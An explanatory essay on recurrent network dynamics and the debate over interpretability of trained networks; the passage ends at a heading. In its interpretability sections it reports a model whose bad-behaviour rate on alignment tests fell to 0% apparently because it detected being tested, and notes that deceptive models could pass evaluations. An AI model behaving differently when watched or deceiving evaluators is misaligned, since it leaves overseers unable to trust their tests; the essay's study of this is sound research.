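# Why deep networks are called black boxes, and how far theory has explained recurrent sequence models

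## What is a recurrent network, and why is it called a black box?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs on a large collection of examples come close to the outputs its designers want. Networks built this way transcribe speech, translate between languages and write computer programs. They are usually called black boxes because people can observe their inputs and outputs, and anyone with the file can read every weight, but no one has a general account of how the weights turn an input into an output.

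Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. They are a good test of the complaint that deep networks are black boxes, because the smallest RNNs are simple enough to work through with a pocket calculator, and mathematicians had a theory of systems that update step by step long before anyone trained a network.

### Networks and training

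A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that is nearly a straight line of slope 1 around zero and flattens out towards −1 and +1 at the ends. Units side by side form a layer, and deep learning means training networks with many layers. Without the curve, a network with any number of layers would reduce to a single linear formula, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

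Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into four components. There is an architecture, meaning the function f(x; θ) itself, where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. There is a dataset of inputs paired with the wanted outputs. There is a task, which comes down to a single number L(θ), the loss, that measures how badly the network does on the data. And there is a learning rule, whose plainest version is gradient descent:

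θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight went up a little. The rule moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step thousands or millions of times, without anyone writing down a method for solving the task.

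### The recurrent update and its three forms

A plain network turns one input into one output and has no way of carrying anything over to the next input. A recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at every step with the same rule:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the item at position t (such as a word turned into numbers or a sample of sound), hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous item, and hₜ is the new state. The network has no other record of the past, so hₜ must hold anything from earlier in the sequence that will affect later outputs. F uses the same weights at every step, so one network can read sequences of any length. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) traces the model to the 1980s. Since then F has come in three main forms.

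The original, or vanilla, form applies a weighted sum and then the curve:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

The matrix W holds the recurrent weights. Its entry in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j's value at the previous step affects unit i at the current step. The matrix U holds the weights for the input, and b is a constant offset. With 100 units, W alone has 10,000 entries.

Gated networks add learned multipliers that decide how much of the old state survives. In the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, as Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, write it, the update is:

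hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ cₜ

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector cₜ is a candidate for the new state, computed much as in a vanilla network. The gate zₜ is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step from the current input and the previous state. Where an entry of zₜ is near 1, the state keeps its old value, and where it is near 0, the candidate value replaces the old one. A second gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Long short-term memory (LSTM), the older and better-known gated design, has separate gates for keeping, writing and output.

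The linear form leaves out the curve altogether:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

The nonlinear functions that a network needs are then in the layers before and after the recurrence. State-space models, a recent family of sequence models, work this way. (In some of them A and B vary with the current input, but the next state is still a linear function of the last one.) With fixed A and B and a zero starting state, substituting the update into itself gives an explicit formula for the state, hₜ = B xₜ + A B xₜ₋₁ + A² B xₜ₋₂ + …. Each past input contributes its own term to this sum, whereas the state of a vanilla network can't be written this way.

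All three forms train in the same way. For a sequence of three items, the final state is

h₃ = F(F(F(h₀, x₁), x₂), x₃)

and this is just an ordinary network three layers deep, with the oddity that all the layers share their weights. Engineers call the step unrolling through time. Once they have unrolled the network they can compute the loss, work backwards from the last step to the first, and find the slope for each weight. A weight in W appears at every step, so its slope is the sum of its contributions from all of them. A sequence of 1,000 items becomes a network 1,000 layers deep. Pascanu and colleagues write out the contribution that connects a late error to an early step, and it contains a product with one factor for each step in between. Long products of that kind tend to shrink to almost nothing or to blow up, which is much of the reason why gates exist.

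### A memory made of one unit

Almost everything in the vocabulary for recurrent networks already turns up in a network with a single unit:

hₜ = tanh(w hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

The network has one recurrent weight, w, and its input is zero except for an occasional pulse. We are interested in what happens to the state between pulses.

If w = 0.5 and a pulse has left the state at 0.5, the next values are 0.24, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03, and after ten steps the state is about 0.0005. Any other starting value also decays toward zero. Ten steps after a pulse, the state therefore holds almost no information about the pulse's size or, for practical purposes, even its sign.

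With w = 2, again starting from 0.5, the state goes to 0.76, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.96, then settles at 0.9575 to four decimals. Starting from −0.5, it settles at −0.9575. The size of the original pulse is lost, but its sign lasts for as long as the input stays at zero, so this network with one weight can store one bit.

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, which here means a solution of h = tanh(w h). With w = 0.5 the only solution is 0. With w = 2 there are three, 0 and ±0.9575. A state of exactly 0 stays at 0, but a state of 0.001 becomes 0.002, then 0.004, and eventually settles at 0.9575. States near either of the points ±0.9575 move toward that point. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which nearby states return, and its basin is the region from which states flow into it. In this network the basins are the positive numbers and the negative numbers, and 0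 is the border between them.

The type of fixed point depends on how a small error changes in a single step. The slope of tanh(w h) at a fixed point h is w(1 − h²). With w = 2, the slope at 0 is 2, so small errors double. At ±0.96 it is about 0.17, so an error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0017. A fixed point is an attractor if the slope is smaller than 1 in size and unstable if it is larger. The change comes at w = 1. Vecoven and colleagues prove that a slightly more complex unit, which also averages in some of its old value, has one stable state for a self-weight up to 1 and two above it. An abrupt change like this, where attractors appear or vanish as a weight varies smoothly, is called a bifurcation.

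All of this also happens in other kinds of recurrent network. *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (2019) classifies the behaviour of a one-unit GRU, treated as a continuous-time system, into three types. In one of them, the state settles on either of two values.

The memory is useful only if the input can switch it. A constant input shifts the fixed points, and for w = 2 both attractors survive as long as that input lies between about −0.53 and +0.53. With the input held at −0.6, the upper attractor no longer exists, and a state that began at +0.96 falls and crosses zero at the twelfth step. Grimes and Erkan, in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, class slides on a 1994 paper of the same name by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, describe this as an escape threshold that an input must exceed before it can push the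 unit into the other attractor. A pulse that lasts only one step has to be much larger, beyond −1.9, to flip the bit immediately. Pascanu and colleagues analyze the same behavior for a unit with a recurrent weight of 5, an example they take from Doya, and find a range of constant inputs over which two attractors coexist.

### From one unit to many

With more units, the single slope becomes a table of slopes called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is how much a small change in unit j now changes unit i at the next step. The table is hard to read directly because a change to one unit usually spreads to all the others. But a matrix generally has some directions along which it only stretches or shrinks, and the factor for each such direction is called an eigenvalue. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the state turns as it grows or shrinks. A fixed point attracts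 when every eigenvalue of its Jacobian is smaller than 1 in size, which applies the rule for a single slope to each direction.

Two unconnected copies of the w = 2 unit produce a new type of fixed point. Each unit can sit at +0.96, −0.96 or 0, so the pair has nine fixed points. The four with both units at ±0.96 are attractors, so the pair stores two bits. At the point (0.96, 0), the eigenvalues are 0.17 and 2, so nearby states approach along the first direction and leave along the second. Such a point is called a saddle. Sussillo and Barak point out in *Opening the Black Box* (2013) that a saddle with one unstable direction can gather states from a large region and send them to two different attractors, depending on the side on which they leave. This makes saddles a natural thing to look for in networks that make decisions.

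Attractors at separate points store separate alternatives, whereas a line attractor, a continuous line of fixed points, can store a quantity such as a running count. For example, a linear network might have two units, the first with recurrent weight 1 and the second with 0.5. The first adds each input to its old value and so keeps the total, while the second halves its old value at each step. With no input, every state whose second entry is 0 is a fixed point, and these states form the line. The eigenvalue across the line is 0.5, so the state returns to the line after a disturbance. The eigenvalue along the line is exactly 1, so the state stays wherever the inputs have put it. Real networks only approximate a line attractor. With a weight of 0.99 instead of 1, the stored total shrinks by one per cent per step, which may or may not matter for the task.

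This analysis relies on the approximation that a nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear one close to a fixed point, and linear systems are easy to analyse. Sussillo and Barak extend the approximation to slow points, where the state barely moves. They work in continuous time, where the same idea gives a slightly different test for an attractor, which is that the real parts of the eigenvalues must be negative. Far from any fixed or slow point, the Jacobian still exists but describes much less of the network's behaviour.

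### Three complaints under one name

"Black box" comes from engineering, where it means a component that people know only by its inputs and outputs. People now use the phrase for at least three largely unrelated complaints about software.

One reason a system may be called a black box is secrecy. For example, a lender may refuse to publish its credit-scoring formula. The formula might be a short sum that the lender's own staff understand perfectly, but outsiders cannot see it. Publishing the formula would solve this problem.

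People also call a network a black box when they can't explain a particular decision it made. A person whose loan application fails wants to know why, and whether the reason was a good one. It might be possible to answer without understanding the whole system, for instance by finding which changes to the application would have reversed the result. Even someone who understands the whole system may be unable to justify the decision to the applicant.

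The remaining complaint is that nobody, including the owner and the engineers, can describe the mechanism at all. A network whose weights anyone can download is as much a black box in this sense as one whose weights are secret. This is the only one of the three complaints that a theory of networks could help resolve, because the other two concern what a company keeps secret and what an applicant deserves to be told.

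Researchers who call recurrent networks black boxes generally mean that the networks' mechanism is unknown. Vecoven and colleagues wrote in 2020 that recurrent cells were still mostly black-box models, about a page before printing the complete three-line equations of a GRU. Sussillo and Barak say of trained recurrent networks that their "mechanism of operation remains unknown", although nothing about the networks was hidden from them either.

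### Why having the weights is not enough

The weights and the update rule determine every output, and anyone can run the network to see its output for a given input. But doing so doesn't help a person predict the output for the next input without running the network again.

The difficulty begins with training because, as Sussillo and Barak observe, training algorithms specify the function to perform but not how to perform it. They contrast trained networks with those that theorists construct by hand to carry out a known mechanism. The one-unit memory above is a constructed network, with a weight of 2 chosen to produce two attractors. Given enough sequences in which the sign of an early pulse matters later, gradient descent might arrive at a weight of 1.7 or 3.1, with no accompanying explanation about attractors. In the Technion's *Reverse engineering trained networks*, Barak's laboratory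 compares this to evolution, whose laws people roughly understand without thereby knowing the biology of a specific organism.

Networks also spread information across many units. Suppose each of 100 tanh units receives the state of all 100, including itself, with a weight of 0.02. If every unit has the same value m, the next value of each is tanh(100 × 0.02 × m), or tanh(2m). This is the same update as in the one-bit memory, with the same resting values of ±0.96. Deleting any one unit shifts the resting value of the others only from about 0.958 to about 0.956, so no single unit or weight holds the bit.

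The weights become harder to read if we pick half the units at random and reverse their signs, so that a weight becomes −0.02 wherever it connects a reversed unit to an unreversed one. The matrix now has 10,000 entries of plus or minus 0.02 in no apparent order, but the network still stores one bit in the same way, provided that the input and output weights change sign to match. Reversing different subsets of the units, of any size, gives 2⁹⁹ different matrices for the same memory. Someone who suspected the trick could undo it with a line of algebra, but researchers studying a trained network have no such hint, and training has usually fitted more than one job into the same matrix. Researchers have often tried to get around this by looking for single units with a readable meaning. They sometimes find one, but the 100-unit memory shows why there need not be any.

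Last, the parts interact nonlinearly, so one cannot study them separately and add up the results. The single unit with w = 2 is again an example. If it rests at +0.96 and receives a pulse of −1, its state dips to 0.72 and then recovers. Two such pulses in a row bring it down to 0.42, and it still recovers. Three in a row take it to −0.16, from where it continues to −0.96 without further input, and the bit has flipped. No definite share of the flip belongs to the third pulse, since that pulse alone would have had no lasting effect, and neither would the first two together. In a linear recurrence, each pulse has an exact share, because the response to three pulses is the sum of the three separate responses. In a vanilla network with hundreds of units, the effect of each unit depends in this way on the current state of many others.

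Simon and colleagues conclude from facts like these that the central challenge for a science of deep learning is complexity, not opacity. Researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value throughout training, and they know the exact equations. Scientists in most other fields know less about what they study. The difficulty is that the dynamics are "nonlinear, coupled, and high-dimensional", and that no one has found a simple description of the data, even though researchers can inspect it.

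This seems right as an answer to the idea that something in a network cannot be measured, but it needs two qualifications. First, Simon and colleagues are writing about how networks learn, and they leave the internal machinery of particular trained networks mainly to mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers the computations inside them. Their argument does extend to trained networks, since the 100-unit memory is hard to read for lack of the right description rather than lack of data, but extending it is a further step. Second, the claim assumes access to the weights. When a company does not release them, the first obstacle for outside researchers is ordinary secrecy. The diagnosis also doesn't establish how bad the complexity is. Simon and colleagues expect to find regularities underneath it, but researchers disagree about whether that hope is well founded or worth making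 central to the field.

### Four things an explanation may supply

"Explaining" a recurrent network can mean any of four things, and doing one does not guarantee that we can do the others. The one-unit memory is small enough to explain in all four ways.

An explanation may establish what networks of a given type can and cannot compute, whatever their weights. For example, a single tanh unit with no input can have two stable resting values but never three, so training cannot make it store a choice among three alternatives as three resting values. Simon and colleagues place questions about which functions a simple model can represent at the beginning of the theory of machine learning. The answers are theorems, so they do not go out of date. But they do not determine what a particular network computes, because the unit that forgets and the unit that remembers belong to the same type and differ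 only in w.

An explanation may describe what one particular trained network does. For the unit with w = 2, the description would include the attractors at ±0.96, the unstable point between them, and the input size needed to switch from one attractor to the other. A good description is much shorter than the list of weights and holds for untested inputs.

It may also give the reason training produced that network rather than another. If w began at 0.5, something in the examples and the learning rule must have pushed it past 1. A person could fully understand the finished mechanism without knowing why gradient descent found it, or whether it would do so again.

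Finally, an explanation may predict what the network will do on new inputs or after someone intervenes in it. Even if training used sequences of only 50 steps, the attractor account predicts that the unit with w = 2 will still hold its bit after 10,000 steps of zero input. It also predicts that lowering w to 0.9 will make the bit fade, and that a single pulse of −1.5 will leave a stored +0.96 intact while one of −2.5 will erase it. Each of these predictions could be false, and checking them takes a few seconds.

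## Should understanding trained networks be central to deep learning?

Few people in this dispute oppose understanding trained networks, but they disagree about how much of the field's effort it deserves and whether anyone can explain a large network at all. A researcher can work out the attractors of a one-unit memory in an afternoon, but a comparable account of a language model might take decades or might not exist. In the meantime, engineers can build better models without one.

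### The case for making it central

Simon and colleagues, writing in April 2026, want a theory of training for scientific, practical and safety reasons. They call this theory learning mechanics. Like the physics of gases, it would predict summary quantities and leave out most of the detail.

The scientific reason to understand trained networks is that the resulting theory might explain more than networks, as theories of earlier inventions did. Thermodynamics came after steam engines but explained much more than how those engines work, and the aerodynamics that followed the first airplanes also helped explain how birds fly. If networks succeed because they exploit some general principle of learning, finding it might teach neuroscientists something about brains.

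On the practical side, their best example is the learning rate. The best rate usually changes with the width of a network (the number of units in a layer), and searching for it on a full-size model is expensive. One line of theory writes the rate as

η = η₀ · widthᶜ

and works out which exponent c keeps a network's internal features changing during training, however wide the network gets. Engineers can then find a good η₀ on a small, cheap model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues show a 2022 experiment by Yang and co-workers on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Under the standard settings the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, while under the theory's settings it barely moved.

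This is a success, but the theory doesn't fully explain it. The mathematics describes networks in the limit of infinite width, while the method is useful only because the best settings stabilize at widths that are practical to train. Work from 2024 and 2025 suggests that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows, which would partly explain why the settings stabilize at these widths.

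Simon and colleagues say briefly that regulators will struggle with a technology that no one can clearly describe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, goes much further on safety in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He traces many of the risks of AI to the fact that developers grow these systems more than they build them. A developer can test a model for deceptiveness by talking to it, but a deceptive model might pass, and Amodei compares the method to asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also discover the tricks that defeat a model's safeguards only by trying them, but they might be able to block such tricks systematically if they could see inside the model. He adds that lenders can't use an opaque model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation, and that a model that predicts protein sequences well may teach biologists nothing about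 proteins.

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal most of a model's faults. He bets that interpretability will produce one within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also worries that AI will advance too quickly for the scan to arrive in time.

Most of Amodei's argument is that the scan is needed, which doesn't show that anyone can build it. As evidence that it can be built, he cites recent research progress and an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This evidence is encouraging but modest. He also says that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, so he is not a disinterested source. His scan also differs from learning mechanics, because a theory could predict the course of training very well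 and still leave a developer unable to tell whether a particular model is deceptive.

### The alchemy exchange

This debate predates today's language models. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post about the debate, explains that he meant the field was relying more and more on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly.

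Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this complaint insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering nearly always comes before theory, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. The telescope preceded optics, for example, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, when no one could guarantee that training would converge. They turned to methods with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking under the street light for car keys lost somewhere else.

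In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that the problem was one of teaching rather than a lack of theory, and that "Math for math's sake won't help." People like LeCun had built intuitions from an enormous number of experiments, but newcomers saw only whole models that worked as if by magic. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems about small building blocks to spread those intuitions. He also agreed that alchemical methods were important and sped the field up.

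*An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which Rahimi and Recht published about a week after the talk, calls for controlled experiments like those of experimental physicists, in place of trying things until they work. Its best example concerns gradient descent. Practitioners adjust their architectures until the usual optimizers can fit them, so an optimizer that lowers the training error faster can do worse on new data. Rahimi and Recht conclude that gradient descent is not especially good at learning and that the field has kept the models that it trains well, a selection effect that a table of benchmark scores would never reveal.

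LeCun's history seems right, but it does little to settle whether understanding should be central. Simon and colleagues use the same steam engine example to argue for theory. The lost decade of neural networks shows the harm in refusing to use methods that lack guarantees, but Rahimi was not asking anyone to do that. After he clarified his position, the two sides disagreed mostly about tone and who should do the work.

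*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* points out that someone who wants to understand the terrain, rather than find keys, does well to start where the light is good. The same reasoning supports studying recurrent networks of one unit or a hundred, which are easier to analyze than large models. Whether anyone can extend the findings to large models is a separate question.

### The recipe or the weights

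A deeper objection is that trained weights are the wrong thing to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, begin by observing that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students understand this code. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody they know feels able to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

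Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is about compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to never lose. No such short list is known for Go. People have long written instruction books about it, but any handful of rules leaves out others that matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording think that recognizing objects is like Go because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a network has to store them. As of 2019, they report, researchers could not readily compress a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were meaningless to people.

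Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison with gases that often underlies hopes for a middle level of description. Temperature and pressure can summarize a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and have short memories. A brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They are writing mainly for neuroscientists, and they advise studying how a brain or a network learns rather than what it has learned.

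In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reaches a similar position from the history of AI. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and search combined with learning did the same in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook methods built on human knowledge of words and vocal tracts. Each time, researchers who built in their own understanding did well at first and then lost to general methods that used more computation. Sutton adds that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

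Sutton's cases are good evidence against building knowledge into a system, but they are hardly evidence about studying what a system has learned, because none of the losing researchers were doing that. His claim about the contents of minds may be true, but chess and speech recognition don't test it. Sutton also advises focusing on search and learning, and a theory of training would be about learning. So one could agree with him, and with Lillicrap and Kording, and still want learning mechanics.

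The compression argument is stronger, but it assumes that understanding a network means having a short description that could replace it. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, borrow a weaker standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand an equation when we can say something about its solutions without solving it. Engineers understand a good deal about fluids in this sense, although nobody has a short list of all possible flows. A telephone directory is also incompressible, but a child can learn in a minute how to look up a name. Some trained networks may be like the directory, with a short procedure that draws on a long list of facts. Others may be like Go, where the exceptions seem to be most of the skill, so researchers have to find out which kind they are studying.

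The recipe also has a limitation, because the same code could produce the unit with w = 0.5 or the unit with w = 2, depending on the training examples. Only one of these units has any memory. It is much easier to find out which one training produced by looking at the weight than by reading all the examples.

### Is the mechanistic programme misguided?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the website AI Frontiers, argue against trying to reverse-engineer networks from their parts. They point out that meteorologists don't follow individual molecules and psychologists don't add up the activity of individual neurons. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture how the model works, then presumably a far smaller model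 could do the same work. They add that any summary will leave out rare cases, which include many of the dangers.

They support this with several disappointing results. In 2020 researchers found that some saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that drove a network's decision, barely changed when the network's layers were set to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months tracing one behaviour in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts they identified did less well after a slight change in the format of the task. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope each item will match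 a human concept. These networks did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in user requests.

The 100-unit memory supports the argument about size. Its 10,000 weights have a one-line explanation, and a single unit could replace the whole network, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict. So they are probably right about complete explanations of networks with no redundancy. Their argument does not rule out partial explanations, which can answer one question about a huge system without replacing it. But the point about rare cases does apply to partial explanations, and it applies most strongly to Amodei's project, because a safety scan that misses the exceptions is of little use.

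Hendrycks and Hiscott do not oppose understanding networks either, and favour representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and which Hendrycks has helped to develop. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford text, answers this kind of scepticism by noting that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, and so ought to be easier to understand than living things. Lillicrap and Kording would agree that a network is easier to understand than a brain. But people design only the architecture and the training, and a network that is easier to understand than a living thing may still be too hard to understand.

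### Five objections to a theory of training

Simon and colleagues list five objections to their own programme and reply to each. The most obvious is that able people have tried for decades without success. They answer that large networks are recent, that the field has grown, and that major sciences usually take several decades. This explains why past failure is weak evidence, but they could have given the same answer at any earlier time and could give it again in 2050. Their list of open problems supports a better claim, because it could prove false. A model's loss falls along a power law as the model grows, so each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by roughly the same factor. No existing theory can reliably predict the exponent in realistic settings. They call such a prediction a decisive test of any theory of scaling, and they expect a theory of training to solve problems like this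 within the next decade.

Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues concede much of this. More than eight years after Rahimi's speech, they still describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science". They expect that building up to language models will take considerable time, and for now they hope for "local theories" of small pieces, such as the learning-rate result. That result is evidence that such theories are useful, but not that they will ever add up to an account of a whole model.

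Some critics hold that only a model's high-level behaviour matters and that a theory of weights and gradients is too low-level to explain it. Defenders reply that the work can be divided among three fields, with learning mechanics as the physics of networks, mechanistic interpretability as the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals as the psychology. This division relies on mechanistic interpretability to connect the other two fields, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that interpretability works. Simon and colleagues themselves call interpretability largely qualitative so far, and say that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

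Simon and colleagues answer the objection that the field needs a theory of data instead by saying that it needs both. They count the theory of data as part of their programme, so it still has to be developed. They disagree with Lillicrap and Kording about how much of the data a theory must describe. Simon and colleagues think that in many cases a model learns from a small set of statistics of its data, and a theory would then need only those statistics. If the balloon example is typical, a theory would need nearly everything in the data. Many experiments on recurrent networks avoid the problem by using artificial data with a known rule, which makes the networks easier to explain but also less like the ones people worry about.

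Finally, AI might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues say that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem on its own, and that people will need a theory they can read to oversee AI. The second claim is a forecast, and I wouldn't base a research programme on it.

The point about oversight is stronger, since it applies even if an AI system writes the theory. But it is more a reason to want a theory that people can read than a reason for people to hurry to write it themselves.

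### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers who look inside trained networks disagree about the goal. Some have the ambitious aim of fully explaining how a network works, while others, more pragmatically, want only enough understanding to solve particular problems.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from the first aim to the second during 2025. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's Neel Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team's own statement, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is milder. It describes real but partial progress and lists the obstacles to anything close to complete reverse-engineering. Networks pack more concepts into their activity than they have neurons. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. And when researchers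 disable one component, others may compensate, so the experiment no longer shows what the component did. (The 100-unit memory, which hardly notices the loss of a unit, is a mild case of this.)

The Google DeepMind team's main example is a problem with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at detecting tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this detection, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team concludes that deep understanding was unnecessary here, and recommends judging all such work by its results on concrete tasks. The team also acknowledges that it is difficult to verify that such an intervention has removed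 the awareness of being tested and has not changed the behaviour through some side effect. A fuller account of the mechanism would help with this verification.

Leo Gao answered for the ambitious side within days, in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that a fix nobody understands may fail without warning on the next generation of models.

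His evidence is that explanations have become smaller. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a small language model. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did it by training new models with sparse connections, so the two results are not directly comparable, and he only guesses that the method will extend to existing models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" with a long way to go before it reaches the most powerful models. Gao says full understanding "might not even be possible".

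A commenter on Gao's post argues that answering even one question about a network with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in it that could invalidate the answer. If researchers settle for less than certainty, the commenter asks, why call the aim ambitious? This seems to me the best objection to the label, but the two groups still differ in their daily work, because one measures the quality of an explanation and the other measures success on a task.

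The split has continued into 2026. Simon and colleagues describe it without taking a side, and propose using learning mechanics to make interpretability's assumptions precise. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later reply to the DeepMind team, accepts that the pragmatic case is appealing when time seems short but calls it "quietly broken".

### What recurrent networks can and cannot settle

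Part of this dispute is about values, which experiments on recurrent networks can't settle. People differ over how much knowledge is worth for its own sake, how long a research bet may take to pay off, and how much risk they will accept from a system they don't understand. Amodei finds it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work, but someone could accept all his facts and still disagree. Google DeepMind lists its wish for results within about ten years as a premise that some readers won't share.

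The claims about feasibility can be tested on recurrent networks. Lillicrap and Kording predict that a network trained on a rich task will have no compact description that works. Hendrycks and Hiscott predict that a short explanation will miss the exceptions. A researcher can test both claims by checking a proposed mechanism's predictions against the network's behavior and counting the failures. Gao and Ganguli also suggest asking which features are shared by all the recurrent networks that solve a given task, and which are accidents of training.

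If researchers can't explain a network of a hundred units trained on an artificial task, even with every weight available, they are unlikely to explain language models. Success on the same network would be much weaker evidence, because Lillicrap and Kording already accept that simple domains allow simple models. Their example is the reflex that keeps the eyes steady while the head turns. To challenge their view, researchers would need a short, accurate explanation of a recurrent network that had learned something as untidy as ordinary language.

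## What can a recurrent network compute in principle?

How hard a trained network is to explain depends partly on what networks of its type can compute. Researchers would have few possible mechanisms to consider for a network that could only count, but might have to consider almost any mechanism for one that could run any computer program. Recurrent networks can fall at either end of this range or in between, depending mostly on how many digits the hidden state can hold and whether the update is linear.

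### A stack in the digits of one number

A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite table of rules and an endless tape of symbols. It can carry out any calculation that a real computer can. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a recurrent network of fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program written on its tape. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), they reduced this to 1,058 units. They also proved that such a network needs about four updates for each step of the machine it simulates, plus the time to read the input.

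Each unit in their network clips its weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1, and all weights and states are fractions. The construction cuts the tape at the square the machine is reading. Each half becomes a stack, a list that the machine can read or change only at the top. To move along the tape, the machine takes a symbol off one stack and puts one on the other.

The tape has no limit but the network has a fixed number of units, so a single unit must hold a stack of any height. It does this in the base-4 digits of one number, q. The first digit after the point is the top of the stack, with the digit 1 standing for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. An empty stack is q = 0. Three short formulas then do all the work on a symbol s:

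push s: q → q/4 + s/2 + 1/4

pop s: q → 4q − 2s − 1

read the top: clip(4q − 2)

Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, and the added constant puts the new top digit in the empty first place. Pushing 1, then 0, then 1 takes q from 0 to 0.75, then 0.4375, then 0.859375. To read the top, the network computes 4 × 0.859375 − 2 = 1.4375, which clips to 1. Popping that 1 brings q back to 0.4375.

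In Siegelmann and Sontag's code, a stack with 0 on top is always stored as a number between 0.25 and 0.5, and one with 1 on top as a number between 0.75 and 1. The gap lets one clipped unit read the top digit exactly. Base 2 would not work because stacks with different top digits can have almost the same value, as with binary 0.1000 and 0.0111. Longer stacks can be even closer, so no unit with a finite slope could always tell them apart. The machine's table of rules is easier to build, since people had known for decades how to make logic gates out of threshold units. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) credits Kilian and Siegelmann with extending the theorem to a broader class of S-shaped curves.

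Siegelmann and Sontag also conclude that no general procedure can decide whether such a network, started from a given state, will ever reach a fixed point. Any such procedure could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which Turing proved impossible. This matters for black boxes because a researcher could know every weight exactly and still have no guaranteed way to find out whether the network settles down.

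### What limited precision takes away

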